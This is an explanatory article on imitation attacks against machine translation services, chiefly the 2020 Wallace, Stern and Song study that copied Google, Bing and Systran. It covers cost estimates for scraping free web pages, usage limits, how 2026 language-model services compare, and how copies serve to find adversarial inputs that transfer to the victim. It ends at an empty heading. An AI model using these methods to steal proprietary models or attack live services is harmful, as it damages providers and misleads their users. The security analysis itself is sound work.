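# Imitation attacks on machine translation services: copying a system through its outputs and using the copy against it

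## What a translation service reveals and what an attacker wants

Machine translation services such as Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing and Systran translate text from one language into another. Customers use them through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The companies keep the underlying models private, so customers see only the translations. In an imitation attack, the attacker sends the service a large number of sentences and trains a model on those sentences and their translations. This imitation model translates much as the original does. The attacker can use it in place of the service, or search it for weaknesses that the service probably shares. Below, the victim is the system under attack, and a production system is a victim that is a live commercial service rather than a model that researchers trained in their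 own laboratory.

Researchers usually call this kind of attack model extraction or model stealing, and they used it on other models before translation systems. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied simple classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a few categories, through the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) did the same to models built on BERT, a large pretrained language model, for an estimated maximum of about $500 in query fees. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) then extended the attack to translation, where the output is a whole sentence, in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. Much of the interest has since moved to general-purpose language models, but the set-up has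 hardly changed. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the threat as an attacker who sends a limited number of text queries and trains a surrogate model on the text that comes back.

### How a translation model builds a sentence

A neural translation model has two parts, as Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, describe it. An encoder reads the source sentence, and a decoder writes the translation one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and it comes from a fixed vocabulary, which for the English–German models of Wallace and colleagues held 32,768 entries. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary, given the source sentence and the tokens already written. The probability of a complete translation is the product of these steps:

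p(translation | source) = p(token 1 | source) × p(token 2 | source, token 1) × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decoder translating the German "Guten Morgen" gives "Good" a probability of 0.8 and then, with "Good" in place, gives "morning" 0.9. The translation "Good morning" then has a probability of 0.72. The simplest way to generate a translation is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search instead keeps several partial translations at each step and outputs the finished one with the best score. In both methods an early mistake can lead to more, because every later token depends on it.

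Training uses pairs of source sentences and human translations. At each position in the translation, the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the human translator's token and computes the negative logarithm of that probability, a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, 0.7 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The program then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight in the model moved a little, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the whole collection of sentence pairs, usually many times.

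A translation service computes tens of thousands of probabilities for every token it outputs, but the customer gets only the text. Wallace and colleagues had no access to probabilities from the services they queried, and reported that most APIs withheld them. To an attacker, such a service is a black box with visible outputs but hidden weights, probabilities and training data. In the big German–English model that Kim and Rush tested, the translation from greedy decoding carried on average 1.3% of the probability that the model spread over all possible sentences. The rest belonged to translations the customer would not see, with synonyms, other word orders or other readings of ambiguous words.

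### Distillation, and what the attacker has to do without

Training one model on the outputs of another is an ordinary engineering technique called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the one that trains on them is the student. Kim and Rush wanted translation models small enough to run on a phone, and they tried two main forms of distillation. In word-level distillation, the student trains to match the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position. In sequence-level distillation, the student needs only the teacher's text. The teacher translates the training sentences using beam search, and the student trains on its best translation of each with the usual cross-entropy loss, as if a human had written them. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) still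 treats these two forms as standard in machine translation.

An attacker who copies a victim is doing distillation under two handicaps. The first is that the attacker does not know what text the victim trained on, whereas an engineer who distils a model normally owns the teacher and has its training set. The attacker works from monolingual text, meaning source-language sentences with no human translation, and most of it will be out-of-domain, meaning different in kind from the victim's training text. A system trained on parliamentary debates may translate recipes badly, and a student trained on its recipe translations will learn from the bad ones as well as the good.

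The attacker's other handicap is that the service doesn't return probabilities, which rules out word-level distillation. Experiments suggest that this loss is small. On English to German, Kim and Rush got better students by training on the teacher's text than on its probabilities, and on Thai to English the two did about equally well. Krishna and colleagues found much the same with classifiers. Their copy of a sentiment model was 91.4% accurate when the victim returned probabilities and 91.3% when it returned only the winning label. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 77.8% with probabilities and 77.1% without.

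Tramèr and colleagues found models harder to copy without the probabilities. With labels alone, their attacks on some kinds of model needed up to 100 times as many queries. But their fastest attacks used the probabilities to solve equations for the model's parameters. A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 queries that return exact probabilities are enough to find them all. An attacker copies a translation model by training on examples instead of solving equations, and the translated text is enough for that.

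### Scoring a translation with BLEU

Most of the results in this field are BLEU scores. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a candidate translation's word sequences match a reference, which is normally a human translation. Suppose the reference reads "the meeting will start at nine tomorrow morning" and a system produces "the meeting will begin at nine tomorrow morning". Seven of the candidate's eight words appear in the reference. So do five of its seven pairs of neighbouring words, three of its six triples, and one of its five runs of four. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four fractions:

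(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = (1/16)^(1/4) = 0.5

The candidate scores 50. One harmless synonym has cost half the points, because "begin" spoils every longer sequence that contains it.

BLEU has two safeguards against inflated scores. The first credits a word only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Sokolov (2015), in *Statistical Machine Translation*, gives the example of a candidate that repeats "the" seven times, against the reference "The cat is on the mat." The reference contains "the" twice, so BLEU credits two of the seven words. The second safeguard is a penalty for short output. In the earlier meeting example, a system that wrote only "the meeting will start" would have four perfect fractions, but its output has four words and the reference has eight, so the penalty multiplies its score by about 0.37, reducing it from 100 to 37. The full score, in the form that *TensorBLEU*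 (2025) restates, is the penalty times the geometric mean of the fractions.

In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, and small differences in score need careful interpretation. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same system's output using several common ways of splitting text into tokens and got results up to 1.8 points apart. Adding a second reference translation raised one English–Finnish system's score from 22.04 to 25.25. A half-point gap between a victim and its copy is therefore meaningful only if the same researchers scored both the same way.

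Inter-system BLEU is calculated like ordinary BLEU, but with another system's output in place of the human reference. If a victim and a copy both write "the meeting will begin at nine tomorrow morning", each scores 50 against the human reference, and the copy scores 100 against the victim. As a baseline, Wallace and colleagues trained two models of the same design (the Transformer, the standard architecture for translation) on the same data, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. Their inter-system BLEU was 62.1, which is roughly how similar two such models are when neither has copied the other, at least for German to English on transcripts of TED talks. A copy that scores well above this has picked up some of its victim's particular wording.

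### What the attacker knows and what the copy is for

Papers on extraction tend to make similar assumptions about the attacker. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021), on BERT-based services, lists four. The attacker sees only outputs, and can send only a limited number of queries, because an attacker who sends too many could alarm the provider and lose the account. The queries may differ in kind from the victim's training data, and the copy may have a different architecture from the victim. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, add limits on computing power and time. An attacker copying a translation service does have plenty of monolingual text and published research on how people build translation models.

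The most obvious motive is money. Google charged $20 per million characters in 2020, according to Wallace and colleagues, and an attacker with a good enough copy can stop paying. They can also compete with the victim by selling translations, without having paid for its data and development. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a provider can't rely on usage fees to recover training costs once copying the model is cheaper than paying those fees. Other attackers want a copy to help them find the victim's errors. A copy may also leak information about the victim's training data, though researchers studying translation have given this motive little attention.

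What makes a good copy depends on the attacker's motive. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes accuracy, the chance that the copy gives the right answer, from fidelity, the chance that it gives the same answer as the victim. The two differ because real victims make mistakes. If a service translates the bank of a river as a place that lends money, an accurate copy gets the word right, while a faithful copy repeats the error. Someone who wants free translations or a rival product needs accuracy and would prefer a copy without the victim's errors. Someone looking for errors needs fidelity, because a mistake that exists only in the copy is useless against the victim. For translation, BLEU against human references approximates accuracy, and inter-system BLEU approximates fidelity.

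Fidelity also depends on which inputs one tests. The strictest standard is functional equivalence, where copy and victim agree on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that for some networks, achieving this would take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width. A copy that falls short of this standard can agree with its victim on ordinary text but differ on strange text. Krishna and colleagues copied a question-answering model using real Wikipedia paragraphs and nonsensical questions. On ordinary questions, the copy's answers overlapped with the victim's at 86.6 on a 100-point scale. On fresh nonsense questions of the kind it had trained on, the overlap was 59.2. Copying does not explain all of that gap, since five victims that differed only in random seed agreed with one another at just 53.0 on such questions. The gap still matters to an attacker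 looking for errors, because the inputs that break a model are often strange. High inter-system BLEU on news articles is encouraging for this attacker, but it is weak evidence that the copy will match its victim on those inputs.

### Why errors matter, and why they carry over

Ordinary mistranslations have already done harm. Wallace and colleagues cite two press reports. The Guardian reported that a Facebook user wrote "good morning" in Arabic, Facebook's software translated it as "attack them", and police arrested the user before the mistake was discovered. The Hill reported that Google drew criticism for translating "sad" as "happy" in the sentence "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China". In both cases, the translation was fluent but one wrong phrase reversed its meaning, so a reader who did not know the original language could not notice the error.

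The Berkeley researchers worry that an attacker could search systematically for such errors, which people stumble on only now and then. The attacker would use adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model produce a wrong or chosen output. An adversarial example is often a normal sentence with a small change, such as a different number or one altered letter. An attacker who has the model's weights can find one through a fairly mechanical search. They compute a gradient as in training, but with respect to the input, to estimate how much each possible token swap would push the output towards the desired mistake. They try the most promising swaps, keep the best, and repeat.

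An attacker can't compute gradients on a black-box system, so they search for adversarial examples on a copy and submit the finished examples to the victim. The transfer rate is the share of examples successful on the copy that also succeed on the victim. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) applies the same two steps, copying and then transferring, to BERT-based classifiers. Examples transfer because models with similar architectures and training text tend to share some weaknesses, even when trained independently. When Wallace and colleagues trained two Transformers on separate halves of one dataset, 11.5% of the attacks built against one also worked on the other. Attacks built on a copy trained on the victim's own translations should transfer more often, and Jagielski and colleagues expect the transfer rate to rise with the copy's fidelity.

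## Copying a translation model in the laboratory

Wallace and colleagues started with victim models that they had trained themselves, so that they could change one thing at a time. When a copy of a commercial service falls short of the original, an outsider can't easily tell whether the attacker sent the wrong kind of text or chose the wrong kind of model. Earlier research on distillation had found that a student model could have a different architecture from its teacher without much harm, but nobody knew how much damage out-of-domain queries would do.

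### The set-up

The researchers first trained each victim to translate German into English using IWSLT 2014, a collection of TED talk transcripts with human translations. They then had the victim translate German sentences with greedy decoding and kept only the English text. They trained a new model on the German sentences paired with the victim's translations. Finally, they scored both models on talks that neither had trained on, and on news articles, which were out-of-domain for both.

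They used two architectures, the Transformer and a convolutional model. In a Transformer, each word's representation can draw directly on every other word in the sentence. A convolutional model combines each word with a few neighbours at a time and links distant words by stacking many such layers. They took the standard settings for both architectures on this dataset from fairseq, an open-source toolkit, and used a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

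In the easiest case for the attacker, the copy had the same architecture and settings as the victim and used the same German sentences that the victim had trained on. The attacker lacked only the human translations. In the harder cases, the researchers changed the architecture, the sentences or both. The replacement set had three times as many sentences and came from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. The paper describes these queries as English, which must be a slip, because a German-to-English victim needs German input. Wallace and colleagues used well-formed sentences rather than random strings of words, which can also help to copy a language model, as Krishna and Papernot (2020) discuss in their post *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*

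### How good the copies were

The table gives the results. The last column is inter-system BLEU.

| Model | Source text | BLEU on talks | BLEU on news | BLEU against victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transformer victim** | talks | 34.6 | 19.8 | – |
| Transformer copy | same talks | 34.4 | 19.9 | 69.7 |
| Transformer copy | Europarl, 3× as much | 33.9 | 19.3 | 67.7 |
| Convolutional copy | same talks | 34.2 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
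| Convolutional copy | Europarl, 3× as much | 33.8 | 18.9 | 63.2 |
| **Convolutional victim** | talks | 34.3 | 19.2 | – |
| Transformer copy | same talks | 34.2 | 19.3 | 69.7 |

Every copy came within 0.8 points of its victim on the talks and within 0.9 on the news. Two copies beat their victims on the news by 0.1. Wallace and colleagues suspect that distillation sometimes acts as a regulariser, which discourages a model from fitting the quirks of its training examples. That may be right, but they report a single score for each setting, and a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance.

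Giving the copy a different architecture from the victim's did little harm. The convolutional copy trained on the talks scored 34.2, which was 0.4 below its Transformer victim. Most of that gap probably comes from the architecture, because a convolutional model trained on human translations scored 34.3. The Transformer copy of a convolutional victim scored 0.1 below its victim. It was 0.4 below the Transformer trained on human translations, and 0.5 below it on the news. A weaker victim may therefore limit how good a copy can be, although these differences are small too.

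The change of text mattered a little more. With the same architecture, switching from talks to Europarl lowered the Transformer copy's score by 0.5 points on the talks and 0.6 on the news, even with three times as much data. The researchers changed the kind of text and the amount together, so the table doesn't show how the copy would have done with an equal amount of Europarl, though it would presumably have done worse.

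An attacker also doesn't know the victim's vocabulary of tokens. Zouhar (2024), in *Stolen Subwords*, tested whether this matters. His victim was the English–German system that won a 2019 translation competition, and his attacker could use up to 10 million sentences drawn from web pages and patents. He trained students with five vocabularies, one of them the victim's own. Their average scores ranged from 34.92 to 35.11, and the victim's vocabulary scored 35.09, so knowing it made almost no difference. In another comparison, students trained on the victim's output averaged 35.47, and students trained on human translations of the same sentences averaged 35.54. As in the much smaller TED experiments, the victim's translations were nearly as useful as human ones.

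Later work on distillation is consistent with this. In *KD4MT*, de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2026) survey 105 papers on distillation for machine translation and conclude that training on a teacher's output text is the most flexible method, since teacher and student need not share an architecture or vocabulary. Researchers now use this method with large language models as teachers, including closed models in the GPT family.

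All of these experiments copied one language pair at a time. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) uses this to question the whole threat. It argues that commercial products support more than 100 languages, so copying every pair would take over 5,000 separate attacks, each with its own source sentences. The attacker might as well build a translation system legitimately. This objection is reasonable for an attacker who wants to clone an entire service, but much weaker for one who wants to sell translations in a single profitable language pair or find errors in one.

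### Why copies learn quickly

Wallace and colleagues also compared how quickly three Transformers learned: the victim, a copy trained on the victim's translations of the talks, and a copy trained on its translations of Europarl. The Europarl copy learned more slowly, but with enough data it still came close to the victim. The copy trained on the talks learned faster than the victim. Both had trained on the same German sentences, so the difference came from the English translations. Wallace and colleagues conclude that stolen translations are sometimes preferable to professional ones. They were better for training speed, but the victim still scored 0.2 points higher on the test.

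The researchers attribute this to machine translations being simpler than human ones. Two good translators may choose different words for the same sentence, and one translator may choose differently on different days. A student model trained on human translations has to spread its probabilities over all these options. A translation model is more consistent, particularly with greedy decoding.

For this explanation the paper relies on Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, who found a way to measure simplicity. They used a program that matches each source word with the word that translates it, and counted how often each translation occurs. For every source word x they then computed the entropy

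H(y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over the possible translations y. Suppose human translators render the German "Raum" as "room" half the time and "space" half the time. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69. If a model writes "room" nine times in ten, it falls to 0.33, and if the model always writes "room", it is zero. The complexity of a dataset is the average over all its source words.

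In one test, Zhou and colleagues took English sentences from Europarl with human translations into German, Spanish and French, and mixed the three languages. The mixture had a complexity of 3.67. They trained a model on it and had the model translate the same sentences, and the complexity of its translations was 2.64. This was lower than the complexity of the human translations in any single language, the lowest of which was 2.81, for Spanish.

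The way the teacher picks its words has a large effect on the complexity of its translations. On English–German news data, complexity was 1.96 with greedy decoding, 1.90 with beam search, and 3.62 when the teacher drew each word at random according to its probabilities. Services usually return something close to the model's most probable translation, which is the easiest kind for a student to learn.

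Machine translations also follow the source's word order more closely. In an example from the same paper, an English sentence begins "For more than 30 years, Josef Winkler has been writing from the heart". The model's German translation also starts with the 30 years and translates "from the heart" word for word. The human translator started with Winkler's name and used a German idiom about the soul. A student can learn the model's version almost piece by piece but may never learn to write the human one.

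Zhou and colleagues, however, studied non-autoregressive students, which predict all the words of a translation at once instead of one after another. These models have no good way to make the words agree. If "room" and "space" are equally likely, such a model can easily mix parts of two different translations. The basic version scored 11.4 BLEU when trained on human translations and 19.5 when trained on a teacher's beam-search output. An ordinary model predicts each word using the ones it has already produced, so it has much less to gain from a teacher's simpler output.

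Gordon and Duh (2019), in *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested ordinary models on German-to-English TED talks and again found that machine output was easier to predict than human translations. They measured this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. On its own training data, a small student had a perplexity of 4.86 with human translations and 2.17 with machine translations. The machine translations also contained fewer distinct words, about 44,000 compared with 51,000.

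But simplicity did not fully explain why the machine translations helped. Small students scored 25.85 with human translations alone, 27.07 with machine translations alone, and 27.28 with both. If the gain came from removing the variety of human translations, adding them back should have cancelled it. Gordon and Duh suggest that the teacher's translations serve as extra examples that help the student learn patterns that hold for new sentences.

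Gordon and Duh's results for larger students are less encouraging for an attacker. Students of the same size as the teacher scored 31.75 when trained on human translations, 30.38 on machine translations and 32.52 on both. Gordon and Duh suspect that machine translations alone would do better if the teacher translated more text. Zouhar's results fit that idea, since his students had 10 million sentences and lost almost nothing. Quantity can't be the only factor, though, because the copy that Wallace and colleagues trained on TED talks lost just 0.2. Together, these results suggest that stolen translations are easier to learn from and nearly as good as human ones, with a clear advantage mainly for students smaller than their teachers. An attacker who also has some human translations would probably do best to train on both.

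### How closely the copies resembled their victims

A copy can match its victim's quality without producing the same translations. To measure similarity, Wallace and colleagues compared the inter-system scores in the table with the 62.1 reached by two Transformers that differ only in random seed. The highest-scoring copies reached 69.7. The paper's text gives the highest score as 70.5, but this seems to be another error, since the researchers use 69.7 again when testing a defence on the same set-up.

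The copy scored 69.7, which makes it clearly closer to its victim than a second model trained on the same data with a different random seed, the baseline of 62.1. But that copy had the victim's own source sentences, which an outside attacker would not have. Europarl queries reduced the score to 67.7, and a convolutional copy trained on the talks scored 66.2. When both the text and the architecture differed from the victim's, the score was 63.2, only 1.1 points above the baseline. This last case is the closest to a real attack, in which the attacker knows neither the victim's training text nor its design.

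The baseline is demanding, however, because the two Transformers shared an architecture and every training example, and differed only in random seed. The convolutional copy shared neither with its victim, but got as close by learning from the victim's output. A fairer comparison would be with a convolutional model trained on human translations of parliamentary debates instead of the victim's output. That model would almost certainly resemble the victim less, but the paper doesn't include one.

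The attacker can also choose a better architecture. A Transformer copy of a convolutional victim scored 69.7, the same as a Transformer copy of a Transformer. A mismatch in architecture is therefore not harmful in itself, and the convolutional copies may have scored lower because convolutional models are worse imitators. An attacker who picks a Transformer, the standard choice, might expect a score nearer to 67.7 than 63.2 even without the victim's data. Wallace and colleagues did not try Europarl queries on the convolutional victim, so this estimate is a guess for victims of a different design.

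Some of the similarity may also not depend on the particular victim. A student of any translation model learns to produce plain, predictable English, and two plain translations of a sentence are more likely to match than two varied ones. Comparing a copy with a model it had not copied, such as its victim's random-seed twin, would test this. If the copy also scored well above 62.1 against the twin, part of the apparent imitation would be due to plainness.

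BLEU is also a poor measure of how often two systems translate a whole sentence identically. Dankers and Raunak (2025) measured this for five language directions in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*. Their teachers were large Transformers trained on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, and their students were smaller Transformers trained on the teachers' greedy translations of the same sentences. Given their training sentences again, the students reproduced the teacher's translation exactly 35.3% of the time.

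Dankers and Raunak also looked at rare, serious failures, which hardly affect an average score. They compared each student with a model of the same size trained on the human translations. The student translated better overall but had memorised more of the original training text. They measured extractive memorisation, where a model writes out a complete memorised translation after seeing no more than three quarters of the source sentence. Among the human translations that the models reproduced exactly, the rate of extractive memorisation was 57% higher for students. Yet the students had trained only on their teachers' outputs, which matched about 18.4% of the human translations. A copy can therefore contain some of a victim's private training text. The risk is lower when the attacker has to query with sentences the victim didn't train on, as in the Europarl experiments, because the victim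 then has fewer chances to repeat what it memorised.

The students also got stuck in loops more often than their teachers, repeating a phrase such as the German "in der Regel" ("as a rule"). They looped 31% more often on average than the same-size models, though not for Polish to English. Students looped less when the teacher used a wider beam search, but an attacker can't choose how a service decodes.

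Some loops and memorised phrases exist only in the copy, which matters to an attacker who is using it to find the victim's errors. One student received the fragment "Electrical industry in Dominican", cut off before "Republic" and a website name. It completed the country's name in German and added the website from memory. Its teacher received the same fragment and completed the name, but did not add the website.

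## Copying Google, Bing and Systran

After the laboratory experiments, Wallace and colleagues tried the same method on the production systems Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing Translator and Systran. They couldn't retrain these systems with one setting changed, so their evidence comes mostly from comparing each service's scores with those of its copy.

### The queries and the copies

The researchers chose two language pairs. English to German is a high-resource pair, meaning developers have plenty of human translations to train on. Nepali to English is a low-resource pair, with far fewer.

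For English to German, the researchers sent each service the English side of WMT14, a public training set of about 4.5 million sentence pairs from a 2014 translation competition. They trained their copies on the services' translations instead of the human German ones. For Nepali they copied only Google, because the other companies either did not offer the pair or translated it poorly. They sent Google about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and roughly two million from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

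Every copy was a Transformer Big, the larger of the two standard Transformer sizes, with its usual published settings. Google, whose translation service was one of those copied, supplied the chips for the study through a research programme.

The queries came from WMT14, a well-known dataset that the services might have trained on. Copying is easier when the service has already seen the text in the queries. Wallace and colleagues say that commercial systems cannot use WMT14 for training, and they also tested whether these services had. A service that had trained on the sentences should translate them unusually well, but each service scored about the same on them as on the competition's separate test articles.

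### How close the copies came

The researchers tested the German copies on those news articles and on TED talks, which were out of domain for the copies. The last column shows inter-system BLEU, which they measured only on the German news.

| Service | Test text | Service's BLEU | Copy's BLEU | Copy against service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, English–German | news | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 |
| Bing, English–German | news | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 |
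| Systran, English–German | news | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 |
| Google, English–German | talks | 32.0 | 31.1 | – |
| Bing, English–German | talks | 32.7 | 32.0 | – |
| Systran, English–German | talks | 32.0 | 31.4 | – |
| Google, Nepali–English | mixed test set | 22.1 | 22.0 | – |

On news, no copy scored more than 0.5 points below its service. On talks, the gaps were 0.6 to 0.9 points. The laboratory copies had lost up to 0.9 points, so copying an unknown commercial system was about as easy as copying a small model the researchers had built themselves.

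The copies also had the same strengths and weaknesses as their victims. Systran was 4.2 points behind Google on news but level with it on talks. The copy of Systran was 3.9 points behind the copy of Google on news and 0.3 ahead on talks. The two copies had the same architecture and were trained on the same English sentences, so the difference between them must have come from the German translations each service returned.

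One example is a sentence that describes the photon as "an extraordinarily banal boson". Systran translated "boson" as "Sohn", the German for "son", and "messenger" as "Botenstoff", a word for chemical messengers such as hormones. Its copy made both mistakes. Bing left "messenger" in English, and so did its copy. The copies of Google and Bing both correctly wrote "Boson", so Systran's copy probably didn't arrive at "Sohn" independently. The researchers picked this sentence as an illustration, so it can't show how often copies repeat errors.

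The inter-system scores of 65.6 to 69.0 are harder to interpret because they are for English to German on news, and the paper's only random-seed baseline, 62.1, is for German to English on TED talks. It is therefore unclear how far the scores are above chance similarity. Comparing each copy with the other services' outputs would have shown whether it had learned its own victim's wording.

The English–German experiment also does not compare copying Google with training on human translations. WMT14 includes human translations of the same 4.5 million sentences, which an attacker could have used without querying a translation service. The researchers did train a Transformer Big on them for a later comparison of attacks, but reported no BLEU score for it. Their results therefore show that an attacker can match Google, but not how much the attacker gains by copying Google rather than using free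 data.

For Nepali, the copy scored 22.0 on this test set, 6.9 points higher than the best public system, which scored 15.1. The researchers built the copy by sending Google about two million sentences.

### What the translations cost

Wallace and colleagues estimated what an attacker would have to pay for the English–German translations. The English text contained 640,654,771 characters, about 143 per sentence. At Google's 2020 price of $20 per million, after a free allowance of 500,000, the bill would have been:

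(640,654,771 − 500,000) × $20 / 1,000,000 ≈ $12,803

Microsoft sold a subscription of up to one billion characters a month for $6,000, which would have covered the whole set with 359 million characters to spare. The researchers found no public price for Systran.

Companies can spend millions of dollars developing a commercial translation model, according to the same paper, so these are small sums for a would-be competitor. Someone who only wants to avoid fees has less to gain. An attacker who buys the training data at Google's price pays to translate 640 million characters. The copy must then translate about as much text again to recover that money, and more to cover the cost of training and running it. Paying for the data therefore makes sense mainly for very heavy users and people who plan to sell translations.

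The cheaper method is to collect translations from a service's free web page. The attacker writes a program that enters a sentence, waits for the translation and saves it. The researchers assumed five seconds per sentence, so 4,468,840 sentences would take 6,207 machine-hours. Amazon's cheapest cloud machine cost $0.0016 an hour at the time, so the total would be about $10. A single machine would need more than eight months, but a hundred machines could finish in under three days for the same price.

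This estimate leaves out the cost of training, as the researchers acknowledge. For a rough idea of that cost, Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* in 2026 lists a maximum of $300 for training a customised model on a customer's own sentence pairs, however many there are. Training a new model from scratch would probably take more computing, but it should still cost much less than buying the data from Google.

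The $10 estimate also assumes that the service never blocks the attacker's machines. That was plausible in 2020, when many public translation pages set no limit on queries, according to Wallace and colleagues. An attacker facing blocks would need more machines, more internet addresses and someone to keep the program working, so $10 is best read as a minimum. But even at a hundred times the estimate, collecting from the web page would cost $1,000, far less than either company's official price.

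### The same purchase in 2026

Official prices have changed little. Google Cloud still charges $20 per million characters for its standard translation model, with the first 500,000 free each month, so translating the same text would still cost $12,803. Google charges by the character, whereas the researchers counted bytes. The two counts differ for letters such as é, which takes two bytes, but they are nearly the same for English text.

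Google now also sells translations from a large language model (LLM), a text model that can do many tasks besides translation. It charges $10 per million characters sent and $10 per million returned. In one of Google's pricing examples, the model returns 3.3 characters for every 3.1 sent. At that ratio, translating the WMT14 text would cost about $13,200.

Microsoft's standard rate for translation is $10 per million characters, according to *AI Translator*, a guide from Turbo360, a company that sells cost-management software. Customers can also commit to a monthly block, and the guide prices 250 million characters at $2,055. An attacker would need three of these blocks. Microsoft's *Azure Translator in Foundry Tools* also lists blocks of one billion and four billion characters.

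DeepL, a German company that the 2020 experiment did not include, is now another obvious target. On AWS Marketplace, its API costs $312 a year for 12 million characters, plus $25 for each further million.

| Service | Price in 2026 | Cost of 640.7 million characters |
|---|---|---|
| Google, standard model | $20 per million after the free allowance | $12,803 |
| Google, language model | $10 per million sent, $10 per million returned | about $13,200 |
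| Microsoft, standard rate | $10 per million | $6,407 |
| Microsoft, three monthly blocks | $2,055 per 250 million | $6,165 |
| DeepL, yearly plan | $312 for 12 million, then $25 per million | about $16,000 |

Usage limits matter more than price on some plans. DeepL caps this plan at 50 million characters a month, so an attacker with a single account would need 13 months to translate the whole set. Microsoft's standard plan allows 40 million characters an hour, according to the company's *Character count and cost estimation for Azure Translate API*, so the same job would take just over 16 hours.

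DeepL also promises business customers that it will not train on their texts, and says it deletes texts sent through its API Pro plan immediately after translating them. This protects customers' privacy, but presumably leaves DeepL with less to examine if it later suspects a customer of copying its model.

### Which models an attacker would now be copying

Someone repeating the experiment today would first have to choose between two kinds of model. Google Cloud's *Google translation offerings* describes a basic service that uses a neural translation model and an advanced one that also includes a language model. Google Cloud recommends the neural model for websites and news articles, and the language model for conversational text such as messages and social media posts. The two kinds may be becoming less distinct. According to SimpleLocalize's *How much does AI translation cost?* (2026), Google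 used its Gemini language models to improve its translations in late 2025, particularly of idioms. SimpleLocalize sells translation software and is a weak source for how Google builds its models.

According to Microsoft, its customers have a similar choice between its default neural model and two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A request can contain up to 1,000 texts with the neural model and up to 50 with a language model. DeepL describes its newer system only as a "next-generation language model".

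The 2020 method should therefore still suit the cheapest and most convenient options at Google and Microsoft, which remain dedicated translation models. The companies' language models may be harder to copy, because the same sentence can have several translations depending on the customer's settings. Microsoft's can follow preferences for tone and grammatical gender, and Google's can adapt to sample translations that the customer supplies. An attacker would need to keep those settings fixed, or the copy would have to learn from inconsistent examples.

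An attacker can also get translations from a general-purpose language model, such as those behind chatbots. In their survey of attacks on language models, Zhao and colleagues use the term "targeted functionality extraction" for copying only one of a model's abilities. The steps resemble those of 2020, except that the attacker sends prompts instead of bare sentences. Researchers already distil translation models from closed language models in this way.

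The attacker's starting point has changed more. Wallace and colleagues trained their copies from scratch, so each copy had to learn German from the victim's output. Zhao and colleagues list a second option, which is to start with a smaller model already trained on large amounts of text and adjust it using the victim's answers. Such a model may have learned a good deal of German before the first query, so the attacker should need fewer stolen translations.

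Zhao and colleagues also report that early extraction methods needed millions of queries, while newer ones use prompts that reveal more about the victim. Translation may benefit less from this than narrower tasks, because a copy has to handle the vocabulary of many subjects and a small set of well-chosen sentences can't cover them all. For a low-resource language such as Nepali, the starting model may also handle the language poorly, so the attacker would still depend heavily on the victim.

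### Disclosure and the security catalogues

Wallace and colleagues took several steps to limit the harm from their experiment. They harmed no real users, and they made their example attacks deliberately ludicrous to avoid exposing failures that could hurt someone. They deleted the translations they had collected and the models they had trained. They also reported the vulnerabilities to Google, Microsoft and Systran, along with a proposed defence.

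But they also published their attack code, which made the method easier for others to repeat. They defended publication by comparing their study with earlier ones that showed gender bias in commercial translation. Those studies embarrassed the companies at first but later led to better systems. The comparison is imperfect, because a paper on bias gives an attacker nothing to use. Deleting the models also means that no one can now run the missing comparisons between systems on the original copies.

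The experiment later became case AML.CS0005 in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue that dates from October 2020 and that the American non-profit MITRE maintains for security teams. ATLAS sorts attacks by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access to a model. According to PromptRiskDB, a public website that reproduces ATLAS cases, the attackers in the final stages used their copies to prepare adversarial examples, which made the services change chosen words, produce vulgar text and drop sentences. PromptRiskDB lists the harm as damage to the company's reputation and to users' trust.

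The second catalogue, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), took its entry from ATLAS. AVID's *Attack on Machine Translation Service* (2023, AVID-2023-V006) files the case under information leak, model theft and adversarial example. It lists all three companies as operators of the affected systems. It mentions successful attacks only on the Google and Systran websites, although Wallace and colleagues also attacked Bing successfully.

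These catalogues list attacks that someone has shown to be possible, whether or not criminals use them. Early ATLAS material blurred this distinction by presenting its case studies as evidence that attacks had moved from the laboratory into the wild. The translation attack worked on live services, but university researchers carried it out.

### How likely such an attack is

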